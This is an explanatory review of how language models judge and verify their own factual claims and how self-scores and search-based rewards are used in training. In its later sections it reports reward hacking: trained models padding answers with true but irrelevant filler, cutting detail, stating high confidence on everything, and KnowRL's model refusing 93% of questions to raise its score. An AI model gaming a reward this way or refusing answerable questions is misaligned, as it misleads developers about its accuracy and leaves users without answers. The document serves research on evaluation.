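*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with unrelated judges. Its benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences on five criteria, including truthfulness. The researchers first calculate how much more often a model prefers its own answers than people prefer them. They then subtract the same figure for six control judges, to remove preferences that language models have in common. Suppose people prefer a model's answers 50% of the time, the model itself prefers them 62% of the time, and the control judges prefer them 55% of the time. The model's self-preference is then 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points.

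In nine of the 12 pairings where a judge graded answers from its own model or a related one, it favoured those answers, by 5.2 to 11.0 points averaged over the criteria. Only two judges graded answers from exactly the same model. On truthfulness, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.5 points, while Llama 3.3 70B was biased against its own by 4.6 points.

Length could explain both figures, because a judge that favours long answers will seem to favour its own if they are long and to underrate them if they are short. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers in all six languages in this comparison, averaging about 315 words, compared with about 180 for Llama 3.3 70B. As judges of truthfulness, both models also favoured longer answers more than people did, by 12.3 and 9.6 points. The control judges did so by only about 4 points on average, so subtracting their verdicts wouldn't remove the whole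 effect.

There are other reasons not to treat these results as measurements of factual self-judgment. The annotators rejected examples that needed extensive fact-checking, one person labelled each pair before a review, and 72.4% of the truthfulness labels were ties. GPT-4o-mini predicted the truthfulness labels barely better than a judge that always answers "tie". Its preference for its own answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects false claims.

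### When familiar facts look like favouritism

None of these methods fully separates self-preference from shared error. Suppose models A and B each write 100 claims, 80 of them true, and A judges both sets. A generates and judges its own claims using the same learned information, so it accepts 76 of its 80 true claims and 14 of its 20 false ones. It has less information about the topics B covers, so it accepts 64 of B's true claims and 10 of the false ones. A's set scores 90 and B's scores 74, though the correct score for both is 80. The gap resembles strong self-preference, even though A would give the same verdicts if someone rewrote every claim in the same plain style and shuffled them.

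The higher self-bias on logical correctness in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study may have arisen because models missed their own factual errors. If people marked down an answer for a false date and the model that wrote it did not, the regression would have counted the difference as bias.

Unrelated models also make many of the same errors. Among the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, when one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that people had rejected. Judges from the same family generally agreed with one another hardly more than unrelated judges did. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Most of these verdicts concern matters of taste, and in 57% of the unanimous errors the judges picked a winner where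 people saw a tie. Even so, the shared errors are a reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

### Verification across model families

Using a different model as the judge can still help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and general knowledge. Each model acted as a solver and as a verifier that reasons about a proposed solution and then marks it correct or incorrect. The verifier's usefulness is measured by

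verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

This difference is 7.8 points for the example judge (87.8% minus 80%), but only 3.7 points for the version that firmly misremembers eight of the false claims.

Models gained least from verifying their own solutions, slightly more when another model from the same family verified them, and most when the verifier came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained no more from self-verification. When the verifier came from a different family, it accepted more wrong answers and helped less the more its own solutions resembled the solver's.

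A model can be poor at grading its own answers without being biased in their favor. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models have already corrected the errors they can find before a separate check begins. If so, the remaining errors are ones they can't recognize, and a second check by the same model adds little.

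Gains were larger for logic and mathematics than for questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid can be hard to produce, but anyone can check it by looking for repeated digits, whereas verifying a birth year usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Davidson and colleagues' tests show that models can sometimes confirm a fact they couldn't produce, but verification probably still helps less with a biography than with a puzzle.

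The gain formula is also optimistic for facts. It estimates the improvement if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In an experiment with 144 pairings and up to ten attempts per problem, the formula predicted well which pairings would improve most. But if a model gives the same wrong birth year every time, as with the unanimous trivia mistakes described earlier, trying again never produces the right one, and the verifier can only help by rejecting the answer and leaving the question unanswered.

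The ranking of verifiers seems more likely to hold for fact-checking than the size of the gains. A model trained on different data has at least some chance of having learned facts that the author model didn't. A developer choosing a second model should therefore look for one that makes different errors from the first on labelled examples, since models from different companies can still make the same errors.

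### What an external check adds

An external check gives the judge evidence that the author didn't have. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this evidence helps, using the ChatGPT of early 2023 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Each model answered a question, then wrote a search query, read a short extract from the top Google result, criticized its answer and revised it, for up to three rounds. The version without tools used the same prompts, but the model had to supply the evidence from memory.

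The table shows ChatGPT's results on 500 questions from each of three sets. F1 here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, with 100 as a perfect score. AmbigNQ consists of search questions that may have several valid answers, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article.

| Procedure | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
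| Revision from memory | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| Revision with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

On average, search added 7.7 points and revision from memory added 2.3. For text-davinci-003, search added 5.6 points, and revision from memory left the score almost unchanged (−0.03). Search helped ChatGPT least on trivia, where it already answered most questions correctly.

Even with search, the model changed some right answers to wrong ones. When the researchers told the system which first answers were wrong and let it revise only those, ChatGPT's average gain rose from 7.7 to 12.4 points, so revising right answers had reduced the gain by nearly five points. An external check still requires good judgment, and a search can return a wrong or irrelevant page. But an external check can correct a factual error that the author and the grader share, which asking the same model again can't do.

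Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a review of work up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves on general tasks when the only feedback comes from prompting the model itself. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as search results or program output, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples.

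Several earlier successes in self-correction came from unfair tests. Some systems used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so they didn't change right answers to wrong ones. Others started with a weak prompt, so revising led to gains that a better first prompt would have produced anyway. According to Kamoi and colleagues, the difficulty is in finding errors, because models can usually fix an answer once they have reliable feedback.

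The survey makes an exception for answers that split into parts that are easier to check than to produce, and cites the lists of politicians in Chain-of-Verification as an example. Biographies fit this exception only partly. They split easily into claims, but those claims may be no easier to check than to write. Chain-of-Verification improved biographies too, so developers can reasonably try it, but the survey's conclusion is a good reason to test it on labelled data rather than assume it will work.

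### The case for asking anyway

Defenders of self-judgment can reply that it doesn't have to correct an answer, or certify it, to be worth having. It is cheap, since one probability per claim costs far less than several searches. It can also be private. A law firm may not want to send names from a confidential memo to a search engine, whereas a model on its own computers can judge the memo without anything leaving the building. (If the firm uses a model through an API, the provider already receives the text.)

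A model's judgments of its own answers are most useful for deciding which claims to check first. The weakened judge, which catches only 30% of the errors in its own text, rejects 14 out of 100 claims, and six of those claims are false. A person who checked those 14 would therefore find six errors, compared with about three if they checked 14 claims at random.

Self-preference matters less when a model ranks its own claims for checking than when it compares its answers with another model's. If a judge adds the same five points of confidence to every claim it wrote, the order in which to check them stays the same. Errors that the author and the judge share do change the order, because they move some false claims to the bottom of the list.

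For that reason, the checker should also review some of the accepted claims. In this example, 14 of the 86 accepted claims are false, including every error the model makes with high confidence. Checking 20 of the 86 at random would find about three errors on average and give a rough estimate of how many remain.

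## Using self-judgment as a training signal

A developer can also use a model's judgments of its own answers to train the next version of that model. The model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to label claims, and the model doesn't need a search engine.

Self-judgment saves time and money because training needs scores for many answers. At about $4 per biography, paying annotators to label 30 biographies of each of 1,000 people would cost about $120,000. Automatic checkers are cheaper but slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic FActScore needed an average of 10.6 seconds and 52 searches to score one answer, even with many steps running at once. The paper's own method makes no searches during training and took 2.0 seconds.

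Training a model on its own scores can only bring out information it already has. Suppose a model says in some drafts that Clara Venn's library opened in 1961 and in others that it opened in 1958. If it gives 1961 a higher P(True), training can make 1961 more common, but it can't teach the model the right date if the model never learned it.

### Self-Alignment for Factuality

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, set out the basic procedure and tested it on two open Meta models, LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B. For biographies, it works like this:

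1. The model writes 30 biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into claims and turns each claim into a question.
3. The model sees each question with the claim as a proposed answer and gives its P(True).
4. The average P(True) of a biography's claims becomes the biography's score.
5. The highest-scoring biographies become "preferred" and the rest "rejected". Each preferred biography forms a pair with each rejected one, except where their scores tie.
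6. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

If the preferred group contains three of the 30 biographies, one person yields up to 3 × 27 = 81 pairs.

DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Let r_w be the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, and r_l the same ratio for the rejected answer. Training reduces the loss

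loss = −log sigmoid(β × (log r_w − log r_l))

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Both ratios are 1 at the start, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

The preference pairs don't identify which claims are false. A rejected biography may have 20 true claims and two false ones, and DPO pushes down the probability of the whole text. The model therefore learns whatever the preferred answers tend to have in common, which could be accuracy or just brevity.

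Zhang and colleagues found that the untrained models were overconfident judges, so they also tuned the judge. They took 49,862 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from a collection of multiple-choice tasks, and had the model answer each one several times. A separate program labelled an answer right if it meant the same as the reference answer. Training then raised the probability of "True" for right answers and "False" for wrong ones. The researchers kept duplicate answers so that the training data reflected how often the model gives each answer, which they say improves calibration.

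The method is less independent than its name suggests. The judge scores a biography without outside evidence, but it learned to judge from tens of thousands of questions with known answers. The method also relies on GPT-3.5 to split each biography into claims. With 20 claims per biography, 30 biographies require 1,200 calls to GPT-3.5.

Training with the tuned judge raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by about 13% and the FActScore of biographies by about 4%. It also gave a FActScore about 4% higher than training with plain P(True), so tuning the judge seems to account for most of the gain on biographies. If these rounded figures are comparable, plain P(True) barely helped, as we should expect given how poorly models do when asked about claims in long answers.

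### Agreement as the score

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) uses neither GPT-3.5 nor the question about truth. Its method, ACPO, also samples 30 answers, but it treats each sentence as a claim and groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence in a large group and loses one for each sentence in a small group, so an answer with two common sentences and one rare one scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a single pair for DPO.

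The researchers trained two models on 2,097 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The table shows results before and after training. The claim counts are rough because they come from multiplying average precision by the average number of claims.

| Model and test | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% → 58.0% | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
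| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% → 82.1% | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Phi-3 mini, biographies | 41.7% → 51.8% | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |
| Phi-3 mini, LongFact | 78.0% → 84.6% | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |

Precision rose in every row, but for different reasons. Llama added true claims without writing fewer false ones. Phi-3 cut many false claims and some true ones.

The scoring rule may explain the difference. ACPO adds up points, so an extra sentence helps only if it is more likely to fall in a large group than a small one. Phi-3's biographies averaged −5.6 points before training, so most of their sentences lowered the score and shorter answers tended to score higher. If Llama's drafts agreed with one another more often, longer answers would have scored higher. A second round of training on Phi-3 made its biographies longer again, and their precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%.

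On average, ACPO scored 1.95 points higher than FactAlign, a method that checks claims against retrieved documents during training. The two papers on self-scoring disagree about which signal is better. Zhang and colleagues got better results from their tuned judge than from an earlier method based on agreement. The ACPO researchers argue that agreement is the better signal, but they didn't test it against Self-Alignment, whose code they say is unavailable.

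### Checking the model's knowledge once

Li and colleagues use outside evidence before training but not during it. A model writes eight answers to each prompt. A smaller model extracts the claims, and a verifier compares each with up to ten Wikipedia documents. After filtering out duplicates and minor details, the researchers turn the supported claims into a checklist of facts the model can state. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a separate scoring model, which then rates new claims without outside evidence.

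Suppose the checklist for a prompt has ten facts, and a new answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the checklist is 6/7. The reward is a weighted average of recall (one quarter), precision (one quarter) and the scoring model's average rating (one half), plus smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

With this reward, the FActScore of Qwen2.5 14B rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. The Wikipedia check should also keep some of the model's false beliefs out of the reward, because a wrong date that appears in all eight answers won't get onto the checklist unless Wikipedia supports it. But the method is only partly self-judgment, since both the checklist and the scoring model depend on retrieved evidence.

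### Training a model to state and use its confidence

Two methods from 2026 use web searches to teach the model when to be confident, instead of using its confidence to choose between answers.

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence figure, which might be 0.3 for a date the model couldn't confirm. They check the claims with VeriScore, and a larger Llama model edits the confidence figures to match the results. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer the edited version. Both versions contain the same claims, so the model learns mainly how confident to be.

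A final stage rewards accuracy while leaving the confidence figures out of the update. The reward is

Σ (z − 0.6)

where z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Each true claim adds 0.4 and each false one costs 0.6.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of supported claims rose after training from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the trained model listed its own claims, while VeriScore had to extract the untrained model's claims from ordinary text. The confidence that the trained model stated in words had a higher AUROC than the untrained model's token probabilities on FactBench, a set of difficult prompts (0.67 versus 0.54), and on LongFact (0.67 versus 0.59). On biographies, the two were about equal (0.68 versus 0.69).

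Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and confidence together. Accuracy on FactBench was almost as high (83.9%, compared with 84.4%), but AUROC reached only 0.62, and about 95% of confidence scores were above 0.9. As more claims became true, the model could get a high reward by being confident about everything. A judge can therefore get worse during training even when the reward penalizes miscalibration.

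*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then base its answer mainly on the reliable steps. To create training examples, the researchers used web searches to find the share of supported claims in each step. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answers so that they depended only on reliable steps.

They report that a score combining precision and recall, averaged over five tests, rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3 14B. Training with a VeriScore reward instead gave 68.0 for Llama and 69.2 for Qwen3. The labels affect what the model includes in its answer, since answers became shorter when the researchers changed reliable labels to unreliable ones and longer when they did the opposite.

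The final answers of the Qwen3 models were also 56% to 63% shorter than before. They may have lost true claims without scoring lower, because the recall part of the score doesn't count true claims beyond a cap.

### What training does to an imperfect judge

An unfairly low rating wastes a few minutes when the judge's ratings are only used to choose which claims a person should check first, but in training it teaches the model to stop making that kind of claim.

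The biography of Clara Venn from the section on splitting has nine claims, seven of which are true. The table compares it with four other drafts, using the same confidence figures. The padded draft adds five true statements, such as "architects design buildings", each with 99% confidence.

| Draft | True claims | False claims | Average confidence | True claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | Liu and Wang's reward |
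|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| Without the two wrong dates | 7 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| Four surest claims | 4 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| "Clara Venn was a Canadian architect" | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Seven true claims plus padding | 12 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 4.8 |

Removing the two wrong dates, as a developer would want, raises average confidence from 0.74 to 0.83. Removing three true claims as well, including Venn's birth year, raises it to 0.93. The one-sentence biography scores highest, though it tells the reader almost nothing.

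Any claim with below-average confidence lowers the average, whether it is true or false. Better calibration wouldn't solve this. Even if claims like Venn's birth year are true exactly 80% of the time, a confidence of 0.8 still lowers an average of 0.83.

The scores in the last two columns rely on outside labels, and both are highest for the padded draft. They rise with each additional true claim, so they don't favour the one-sentence biography, but a remark about architects raises them as much as a fact about Venn. Liu and Wang guard against irrelevant claims by giving a reward of −1 to any response that fails a relevance check.

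Li and colleagues show how large the effect of such incentives can be. They trained Qwen2.5 14B with several rewards, including one based on P(True), and tested it on LongFact and LongWiki, another set of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of LongFact comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Win rate |
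|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| P(True) | 56.7% | 49.8% | 71.8% | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| Scoring model only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and scoring model | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

Training on P(True) raised precision on LongFact by about three points but cut recall by more than half. The scoring model was trained on claims checked against Wikipedia, yet using it alone still cut recall on LongWiki from 66% to 37%. A better-informed judge still leaves an incentive to omit facts, but the checklist removes it because each omission lowers the reward.

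Retrieval helps with errors that the model makes both as author and as judge. Suppose Venn's library opened in 1961, but 20 of 30 drafts say 1958, the other ten say 1961, and the model rates 1958 as more likely. Both Self-Alignment and ACPO would tend to choose drafts with the wrong date, and training would make the mistake more common. A reward based on search results would favour 1961 if the search found accurate pages.

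### Shorter answers and irrelevant facts

A reward based on search can still be easy to exploit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2026) found that training for factual precision alone can make answers shorter and less detailed, because writing one correct fact is much easier than writing 50 without a mistake.

In one experiment, researchers generated ten answers to each prompt and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answer with the highest VeriScore precision. Average precision on six tests rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they used DPO, they kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The more precise answer was usually shorter, so without this limit the model would have learned to write less.

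They then designed a reward with three parts:

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer, and S is the number of those claims that the search results support. R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

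| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The precision part didn't shorten answers in this experiment, possibly because the 1 in the denominator favors longer ones. If all claims are true, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 and an answer with 50 scores 0.98. The model raised its reward by adding true statements that had little to do with the question.

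For example, when asked about Leon Wildes, an early version called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A developer who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would choose the reward in the third row, which produced the answers the judge rated lowest.

### Five methods under equal conditions

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods that train models to be more factual. They rebuilt each method as closely as they could to its original form, but none reproduced in full.

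| Method | Main training signal | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision according to retrieved documents | More accurate biographies, but less helpful answers than its paper reported |
| FactAlign | Search-based scores for answers and sentences | The released model improved, but a retrained model got worse |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with credit for refusing | The reported score rose, mainly because the released model refused more questions |
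| FactGRPO | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward | Slightly higher precision and less detail after a tenth of the original training |
| FAITH | Reference answers and agreement among the model's samples | Gains on two of four datasets, much smaller than reported |

Some of these failures have causes other than the method. The retrained FactAlign model, for instance, lacked the general-purpose data used in the original training, and the FactAlign paper reports slightly worse results without that data.

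KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model answers fewer questions correctly. Its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, went from 2.0% to 5.7%, but this figure leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93.0% of the 500 questions, compared with 10.2% for the original model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward makes refusing attractive. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the chance of being right is p, an attempt is worth

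2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

on average, which exceeds 1 only when p is above two-thirds. On questions as hard as these, the model gains more by refusing almost everything.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests. The table shows the results for biographies. In the last two columns, a supported claim counts only if it is also relevant to the person. F1 is calculated for a reader who wants 20 supported claims.

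| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

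FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FAITH's first training stage uses the short reference answers from trivia questions, and the model kept giving short answers when asked for a biography.

Only FactGRPO made a statistically significant gain, of 0.017 in the last column. The gain was no longer significant when the researchers assumed that a reader wants 23 supported claims instead of 20. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points of accuracy and FAITH lost about 25, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model.

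These results cast more doubt on the published gains than on what the methods can achieve at their best. The researchers trained each method only once, on one fairly small model, with less computation than the original papers used. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, so their result doesn't rule out the much larger improvement that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported after about 3,700.

However, they can show what a reward encourages. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are true but irrelevant to the prompt. One version, when asked about a humorist called Shaolin, responded that it had no information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The factuality part of its reward was 0.84. The relevance part could add at most 0.1 to the reward for any answer, so it did little to discourage filler.

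But the short training run didn't clearly teach the model to write more filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for the models that wrote full-length answers. The evidence that training itself makes answers less relevant comes from the falling win rates in the original experiments.

Amatya and colleagues also scored each model's answers with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model higher than the FLAME model. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model highest, but only because every other model failed the format check.

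Checking claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. It also moved FLAME and FactGRPO from just below the untrained model to just above it. A developer comparing training methods should therefore use the same evidence for every method and report the number of relevant claims and the refusal rate alongside precision.

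The reproduction did not include Self-Alignment, ACPO, Li and colleagues' method or the two confidence-training methods, so the evidence for them still comes from their developers. Of the five methods it did include, only FAITH uses the model's own agreement across samples. FAITH combines this agreement with reference answers, so its failure on biographies is weak evidence about agreement as a training signal.
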